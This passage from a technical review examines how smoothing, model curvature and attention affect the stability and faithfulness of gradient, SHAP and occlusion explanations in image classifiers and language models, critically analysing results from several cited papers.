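Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure the fidelity error of smoothing as the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the original gradient. For a network with $d$ input features, they prove that this error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\Lambda$ depends on the norms of the weights. This is the curvature bound applied to noise, since $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature and the noise moves the input by at most $\sigma\sqrt d$ on average.

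The bound grows in proportion to the noise, but the error does not have to. For $x_1 x_2$, the error is zero at every noise level. In a smooth model, noise in opposite directions cancels to first order, so for small noise the error generally grows with $\sigma^2$. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1)$, the error is 0.34 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.67 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.70 at $\sigma = 1$, and it never exceeds 0.71.

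The proof also requires a smooth activation function. Very close to a kink in a ReLU network, even faint noise can change the gradient by a fixed amount, so no bound proportional to $\sigma$ can hold there. Still, in Ye and Farnia's experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the fidelity error rose steadily with the noise.

Their main interest is in stability when the training data change, not when the input changes. They bound how much a map can differ after someone replaces one training example. Smoothing multiplies that bound by a factor proportional to

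$$\sigma^{-1/(1 + \beta c)},$$

where $\beta$ is a limit on the curvature of the loss in the weights and the learning rate at step $t$ is at most $c/t$. The exponent matters a great deal. If $\beta c = 1$, the noise has to quadruple to halve the bound. For a ten-layer network with weight norms of 1 and inputs no longer than 1, Ye and Farnia's own formula gives $\beta = 3{,}100$. With $c = 0.1$, doubling the noise then lowers the bound by only 0.2%. So the theorem explains little of what smoothing does in deep networks.

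Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their gradient maps for 512 test images. Smoothing the maps with noise of 15% of the pixel range increased the number of top-500 pixels they shared from roughly 60 to 110. Chance would give about 5. The overlap score, which is the number of pixels in both selections divided by the number in either, doubled from 0.061 to 0.122. Smoothing also increased the overlap between networks with different training recipes and between ResNet34 and ResNet50.

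Even after smoothing, nearly four fifths of the top pixels differed between two networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data. Structural similarity improved less consistently. For Grad-CAM, it fell from 0.872 to 0.846 in the networks with separate training sets, although the overlap of top pixels rose.

A lemma in the same paper does concern changes in the input, and shows that the gradient of the blurred model moves at most $L/\sigma$ times as far as the input. This bound is slightly looser than the $0.80\,L/\sigma$ from correcting Agarwal and colleagues' argument, but the lemma's proof is valid as written.

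### Sharp corners and high frequencies

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace grainy saliency maps to the ReLU itself. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves, and a sharp corner needs many short ones. For a ReLU, the amplitude of the wave with frequency $\omega$ shrinks only as $1/\omega^2$, while for the smooth softplus curve it shrinks exponentially. Differentiating multiplies each amplitude by $\omega$, so the high frequencies count for more in the gradient than in the output. Blurring with Gaussian noise multiplies each amplitude by

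$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2},$$

which leaves long waves almost unchanged and removes short ones. SmoothGrad is therefore a low-pass filter, like the one that cuts the hiss from a recording.

In the earlier example $f(x) = x + 0.0001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$, a tiny ripple makes the gradient swing between 0 and 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-50}$, so SmoothGrad is almost exactly 1 everywhere. It differs from the original gradient by up to 1, yet it predicts the effect of a step of 0.01 to within 2%, while the original gradient can be wrong by 100%.

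This frequency describes how the output varies with pixel values, whereas the frequency visible in a saliency map describes how the scores vary from pixel to pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two, arguing that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in the network's function show up as fine grain in the map. Their theory relies on approximating networks by kernel methods, and they advise caution where that approximation is counterintuitive.

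A smooth model does not always have a smooth gradient map. A linear model whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern has no kinks or curvature. Its gradient map shows that same pattern for every image, so the map is stable and correct even though it is as grainy as a map can be.

The *expected frequency* of a map, which is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by power, measures how fine its grain is. In convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, sharper activations gave a higher expected frequency on average over ten training runs.

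To measure faithfulness, they treat each explanation method as the gradient of some substitute model $\tilde f$. The *explanation gap* is the total squared difference between the two gradients over the training data:

$$\int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx .$$

For most methods $\tilde f$ is unknown, so the paper instead reports how much each method's expected frequency differs from that of the plain gradient. The table compares a ReLU network trained on Imagenette with a softplus network of sharpness $b = 0.9$. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

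| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

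The plain gradient of the softplus network is less grainy than any explanation of the ReLU network, smoothed or not. Smoothing that gradient changes it very little. This fits Tan and Tian's view that a smoother model doesn't need a smoothed explanation, although the softplus network's gradient explains only that network.

On ImageNet, the gap for a ResNet50 was 0.017 with SmoothGrad and 0.130 with Grad-CAM, the largest gap of any method. The expected frequency printed for Grad-CAM, 1.133, does not fit that gap. It is probably a misprint for 0.133, which is 0.130 below the gradient's value of 0.263.

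A small gap in these tables is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the proxy compares only the average frequency of two maps and ignores where the highlights are. If a method moved every highlight from the dog to the sofa without changing its texture, the gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance to shifts as an advantage. For SmoothGrad, the proxy is unnecessary because the SmoothGrad map is the substitute's gradient, so one can subtract it directly from the original model's gradient.

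### Faithful to which function, and over what distance?

The fidelity error and the explanation gap both treat the original gradient as the correct answer, so a smoothed map can never beat it. Infidelity compares predictions with the model's actual outputs, and there the best attribution depends on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity:

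$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big] .$$

Suppose $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each feature. Then $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ is $s^2$ times the identity matrix, and by Stein's lemma the attribution with the lowest infidelity, $\phi^*$, is the average gradient over the same noise. This is SmoothGrad with $\sigma = s$. The infidelity of any other attribution $\phi$ is higher by $s^2\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2$.

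The next table applies this to the maximum at $(1.01, 1)$. It shows infidelity divided by the mean squared change in output, so an attribution of all zeros would score 1.

| Size of perturbation, $s$ | Gradient | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.01$ | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The gradient is exact for the smallest perturbations, so smoothing can only add error. For the largest perturbations, the gradient is hardly better than an attribution of all zeros, and SmoothGrad with noise matched to the perturbations halves the error.

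The Fourier description shows how far this generalises. Averaged evenly over the input space, the infidelity that SmoothGrad adds to the lowest possible value is proportional to

$$s^2 \int \|\omega\|^2\, |\hat f(\omega)|^2 \left(e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2} - e^{-s^2\|\omega\|^2/2}\right)^2 d\omega ,$$

where $|\hat f(\omega)|$ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency $\omega$, provided the integral is finite. As $\sigma$ rises from 0 to $s$, the bracket shrinks at every frequency, and beyond $s$ it grows. The average change in the map when the input moves keeps falling as $\sigma$ rises. So smoothing improves both stability and faithfulness up to $\sigma = s$, and past that point it gains stability at the expense of faithfulness.

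Yeh and colleagues' infidelity curve on MNIST has this shape, although they used other kinds of noise. So their result and Tan and Tian's can both be correct about SmoothGrad, at different noise levels. But the formula is an average, so smoothing can still make the explanation worse at individual inputs, as it did at $(1, 1.01)$.

The noise can be chosen to match the change being studied. Someone studying how a tiny adversarial change could alter the output needs the plain gradient, or very faint smoothing. Someone studying how a classifier responds to camera noise can set $\sigma$ to the level of that noise. Gaussian noise is the wrong perturbation for studying the effect of deleting a feature, which occlusion or SHAP can measure more directly. A published SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret without its noise level, because the same model and image can give $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$ depending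 on the noise.

Ye and Farnia similarly distinguish by purpose, recommending that fidelity come first when looking for the cause of a misclassification, and stability when using a network to learn about the data. In the second case the network is only a means of studying the data, so a map that describes many similar networks may be more useful than one that describes a single network exactly. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) proposes making the choice explicit by optimising explanations for a chosen balance of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Because stability compares the explanations of pairs of inputs, the method has to choose the explanations of many inputs together.

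A conflict remains when an attribution is meant to describe very small changes and also stay the same between nearby inputs. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the correct attribution for very small changes jumps from one feature to the other where $x_1 = x_2$. No noise level can remove that jump without making the attribution wrong on at least one side.

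## Does the link hold for transformers and language models?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. A language model's inputs are words, which can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. People often explain a transformer's output with its attention weights instead of a gradient.

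### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A self-attention layer replaces each token (a word or part of a word, stored as a vector) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof is simplest when each token is a single number. The output at position $i$ is then

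$$f_i(x) = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights. If $x_i = 0$, all $N$ tokens get the same weight, and the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ is $a$ times the variance of the tokens, plus $1/N$. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. For example, take the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $a = 1$. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

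Real inputs, however, are bounded. A finite vocabulary has a largest token embedding, and layer normalisation, which most transformers use, limits the size of the vectors inside the network. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that on bounded inputs of length $n$, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is at most $\sqrt n$, up to a constant factor. This bound is tight for reasonable lengths, and for very long inputs a bound that does not depend on $n$ applies. So the guarantees for SHAP and occlusion can still apply to transformers, but they may get weaker as the text gets longer.

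Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that compares tokens by distance instead of dot product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs if the layer uses one set of weights for the comparison instead of the usual two.

The curvature bound applies to transformers without any change to the attention layer. It needs only a limit on the Hessian between two inputs, here two sets of embeddings. The formulas that compute such a limit from weight norms do not apply, because they assume each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights.

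### Attention weights and entropy

For two tokens with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the softmax gives weights of $p$ and $1 - p$, where $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)})$. The gradient of the smoothed maximum has the same formula, with the sharpness $b$ corresponding to the size of the scores. An attention map can therefore jump from one token to another as a gradient can, and larger scores make the jump sharper.

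In the study that found steadier gradients at high learning rates, Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of attention weights to their entropy, $-\sum_j A_j \log A_j$. Entropy is highest when every token gets the same weight and zero when one token gets all the weight. A minimum on a layer's entropy therefore limits how far its attention map can move. For two tokens, a minimum of 0.50 keeps each weight between 0.2 and 0.8, so the map can move by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.85. A minimum of 0.69, just under the highest possible entropy, keeps the weights between 0.46 and 0.54 and limits the movement to 0.11.

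More generally, their proposition is that the largest possible change shrinks as the floor rises. The proof is that raising the floor removes some patterns from the set of possible attention patterns and adds none, so the greatest distance between any two patterns in the set can't grow.

A high learning rate may therefore make gradient explanations steadier while giving attention maps more room to change. Mehrpanah and colleagues observed that it increases the norm of the weights that produce the attention scores, and Zhai and colleagues showed that a larger norm lowers the entropy floor.

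The proposition does not show that attention maps will change more. It gives only an upper limit on change, taken over all attention patterns above the entropy floor, and that limit does not depend on the size of the perturbation. A layer that always puts all its weight on the first token has an entropy of zero, but its attention map never changes. Training could also make the actual change smaller than this limit. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that methods for steadying gradients often do not transfer to attention maps, and the evidence for this has to come from their experiments.

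One experiment compared vision transformers trained on Imagenette with the usual softmax attention and with an unnormalised kernel. The kernel applies a smooth function (GELU) to the query and key vectors before multiplying them. The resulting attention weights don't have to add up to 1, so there is no entropy floor. The table shows how far an attack moved each map, measured after scaling the maps to length 1.

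| Explanation | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, high rate | Kernel, low rate | Kernel, high rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

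(Rollout and flow trace attention back through the layers to the input.)

The high learning rate made three of the maps much less stable with softmax, but with the kernel it made three more stable and the remaining one less stable. These gains are relative to the kernel network's own baseline. The softmax network at the low rate still had more stable maps than the kernel network at the high rate, except for attention flow.

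Adversarial training improved four of the five softmax maps. For example, it reduced the change in attention flow from 0.19 to 0.16. The average entropy in the adversarially trained network was almost at its maximum. This fits the proposition, but an attention map that is nearly uniform for every image contains little information.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit less well. Mehrpanah and colleagues say the gains require kernel attention, yet the high rate lowered the score for last-layer attention from 0.91 to 0.00 with ordinary softmax. The score of 0.91 is also hard to reconcile with the reported entropy. The low-rate network's average was 4.15883, and the maximum for 64 image patches is 4.15888. Maps that close to uniform can differ by only a few hundredths on this scale. Either the attack greatly lowered the entropy, or the reported values don't describe the maps under attack.

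The kernel helped only with GELU, so it is not a general remedy. On STL10, the high rate raised its rollout score from 0.12 to 0.61, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data. They present the kernel as a way to test the role of normalisation. It can't reuse the weights of a pretrained softmax model.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

A text input can be changed either by adding noise to its embeddings or by replacing, deleting or reordering words. Adding noise allows arbitrarily small steps and ordinary gradients, but the result usually corresponds to no actual word. Editing the words produces a text that someone could write, but the change can't be made arbitrarily small.

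Limiting the model's sensitivity to word changes also limits changes in its occlusion scores. Suppose that replacing any one word changes the output by at most $c$, even when another word is missing. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so it changes by at most $2c$. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the lead of word $i$ over word $k$ is

$$f(x_{-k}) - f(x_{-i}),$$

which also changes by at most $2c$. The top word therefore keeps its place if it leads every other word by more than $2c$. With $c = 0.02$, a lead of 0.05 is safe.

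Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, use both kinds of perturbation. Their *sensitivity* score is the smallest amount of noise that changes the prediction when added only to the embeddings of the top-scoring words. They treat an explanation with a lower score as more faithful, since changing the words the model relies on should affect the prediction most. "Sensitivity" here describes the explanation rather than the model. Their *stability* score is the rank correlation between the explanations before and after replacing words with synonyms. They search for synonyms that change the word ranking as much as possible while changing the model's output by no more than a set amount.

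They compared these with two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows results for BERT, a language model from 2018, on short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Sufficiency here measures a loss of performance, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Noise needed (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
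| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 | −0.34 |
| Length of gradient | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Occlusion did best in both removal tests, while the length of the gradient did best on the new scores. A linear model shows why. If the prediction changes once the output falls by $m$, and $g_i$ is the gradient for word $i$, the smallest sufficient noise on a set $S$ of words is

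$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} \|g_i\|^2}} .$$

The words with the longest gradients need the least noise, so ranking by gradient length is optimal by definition. But removing a word changes the output by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding, which can be small even when the gradient is long. As Yin and colleagues also point out, the first test measures the effect of altering a word, while the second measures the effect of removing it.

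The scores disagree, but this comparison can't show which of them tracks faithfulness, because the experiment has no independent record of what BERT relied on. A perfect stability score doesn't establish faithfulness, since even a fixed ranking by word position would get one. One of Yin and colleagues' own methods did best on both new scores. It ranks words by how far an attack moves their embeddings, and the noise test uses the same kind of attack, which probably gives the method an advantage.

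Other definitions of stability for text are looser still. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures stability as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of pairs of texts with the same label. But if one negative review complains about the acting and another about the plot, a faithful method should explain them differently.

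### How often does the top word change?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured stability in larger language models. They computed an occlusion score for every word, changed the text, and checked whether the top word was still the same. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which it was not:

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}(x_i) \ne \mathrm{top}(\tilde x_i)\big],$$

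where $\tilde x_i$ is the changed text.

The study compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoders. The encoders have 110 to 125 million parameters and a classification layer on top. The decoders generate text and were prompted to name a label. For each model, the study used 200 texts from each of three datasets of reviews and news, and applied six types of change to the texts at three levels of severity.

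| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, same label | Label unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

The flip rate fell by 44%, from an average of 0.149 for the two smallest decoders to 0.083 for the largest. Part of the drop could come from changed predictions, since a different label may need a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate using only cases where the label stayed the same. It still fell by 42%, from 0.129 to 0.075, so changed labels explain little of the trend. These figures imply that when the label did change, the top word changed roughly 60% to 70% of the time.

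This control does not account for changes in confidence. A model can predict the same label while that label's probability drops from 99% to 55%, which may justify a change in the top word.

The type of change made a large difference.

| Change to the text | Encoders | Decoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms or translation to German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

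For swapped or deleted characters, the decoders' flip rate was 72% to 74% lower than the encoders'.

The formula may account for much of the first row. As written, it compares the positions of the top words, and deleting a word shifts every later word. Suppose the explanation never changes and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-word text. Deleting one word then produces a "flip" 53% of the time, and deleting four produces one 84% of the time. Averaged over the three severities and texts of 20, 40 and 200 words, the rate is about 0.81, close to the encoders' 0.834. This problem doesn't arise if the software compared the words themselves, but that comparison is not in the paper's definition.

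The decoders' low rates could also be an artifact of how ties are broken. When words tie for the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a very confident model gives the same probability no matter which word is missing, every score is zero and the first word is chosen both times. The explanation then counts as stable although it identifies nothing. Larger models may be more confident, so ties could also produce the trend with size. Reporting how often ties occurred would settle this. A second measure, the overlap between the top five words, also rose with size, from 0.85 to 0.89, but ties could affect it too.

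The encoder results are also in doubt, because Zhang and colleagues report neither the encoders' accuracy nor how they trained the classification layers. RoBERTa kept its label in 100% of cases on all three datasets, even though some changes deleted a fifth of the words. An untrained layer could produce this result by giving nearly every text the same label, and its occlusion scores would then be tiny and arbitrary.

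The comparison also confounds architecture with size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because every decoder is more than 50 times larger than either encoder. The trend among decoders is better evidence, but it comes from four models from 2024, and only one of them has 70 billion parameters.

How often the label stays the same is a rough measure of a model's sensitivity. By this measure, the larger Llama model was less sensitive than the smaller one and had steadier explanations, but the encoders were the least sensitive of all and had the least steady explanations. So even taken at face value, the study's results don't show a consistent link between sensitivity and how steady the explanations are.

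### Repeated information in a prompt

Long prompts often repeat a fact or instruction. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this repetition makes attributions shift when someone rewords or reorders the prompt, even if the output stays the same.

Suppose a prompt says twice that the answer should be in French. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Once one copy is deleted, occlusion attributes the instruction's whole effect to the other, because removing that one too changes the output a lot. This is why the bound of $2c$ has to cover texts with another word or passage missing.

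Sengupta and colleagues propose scoring each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides, but this does not solve the problem. They prove that two exact copies both score zero, but also claim that adding redundant material leaves the original scores unchanged. These claims conflict, because adding a copy of a useful instruction lowers the original's score to zero. SHAP would instead divide the credit between the copies.

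### Which links have been measured on large language models?

Researchers have measured model sensitivity and explanation stability in large language models, but apparently not both in the same experiment.

| Link | Image or tabular models | Large language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower curvature, steadier gradients | Proved, and supported by several training experiments | The proof applies to embeddings; no known measurement |
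| Lower slope, steadier SHAP and occlusion | Proved, and supported by experiments with weight decay | The proof applies to bounded inputs; Zhang and colleagues measured stability but not slope |
| Adversarial training, sparser or steadier gradients | Measured, with mixed results for stability | No known measurement |
| Less sensitive model, more faithful explanation | Measured, with mixed results | No known measurement |

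Li and colleagues' text classifiers come closest to filling the last row, but their training method also used explanations directly.

A simple experiment could test the second link. Xu and colleagues found that storing LLaMA-2-7B's weights with 3 bits each noticeably increased its input gradients, although its loss hardly changed. The experiment would compute occlusion scores for the same texts with the original and the 3-bit model, and check whether the top word changes more often in the 3-bit model. Because the two versions have the same architecture and nearly the same loss, this would isolate the effect of larger gradients much better than comparing models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.
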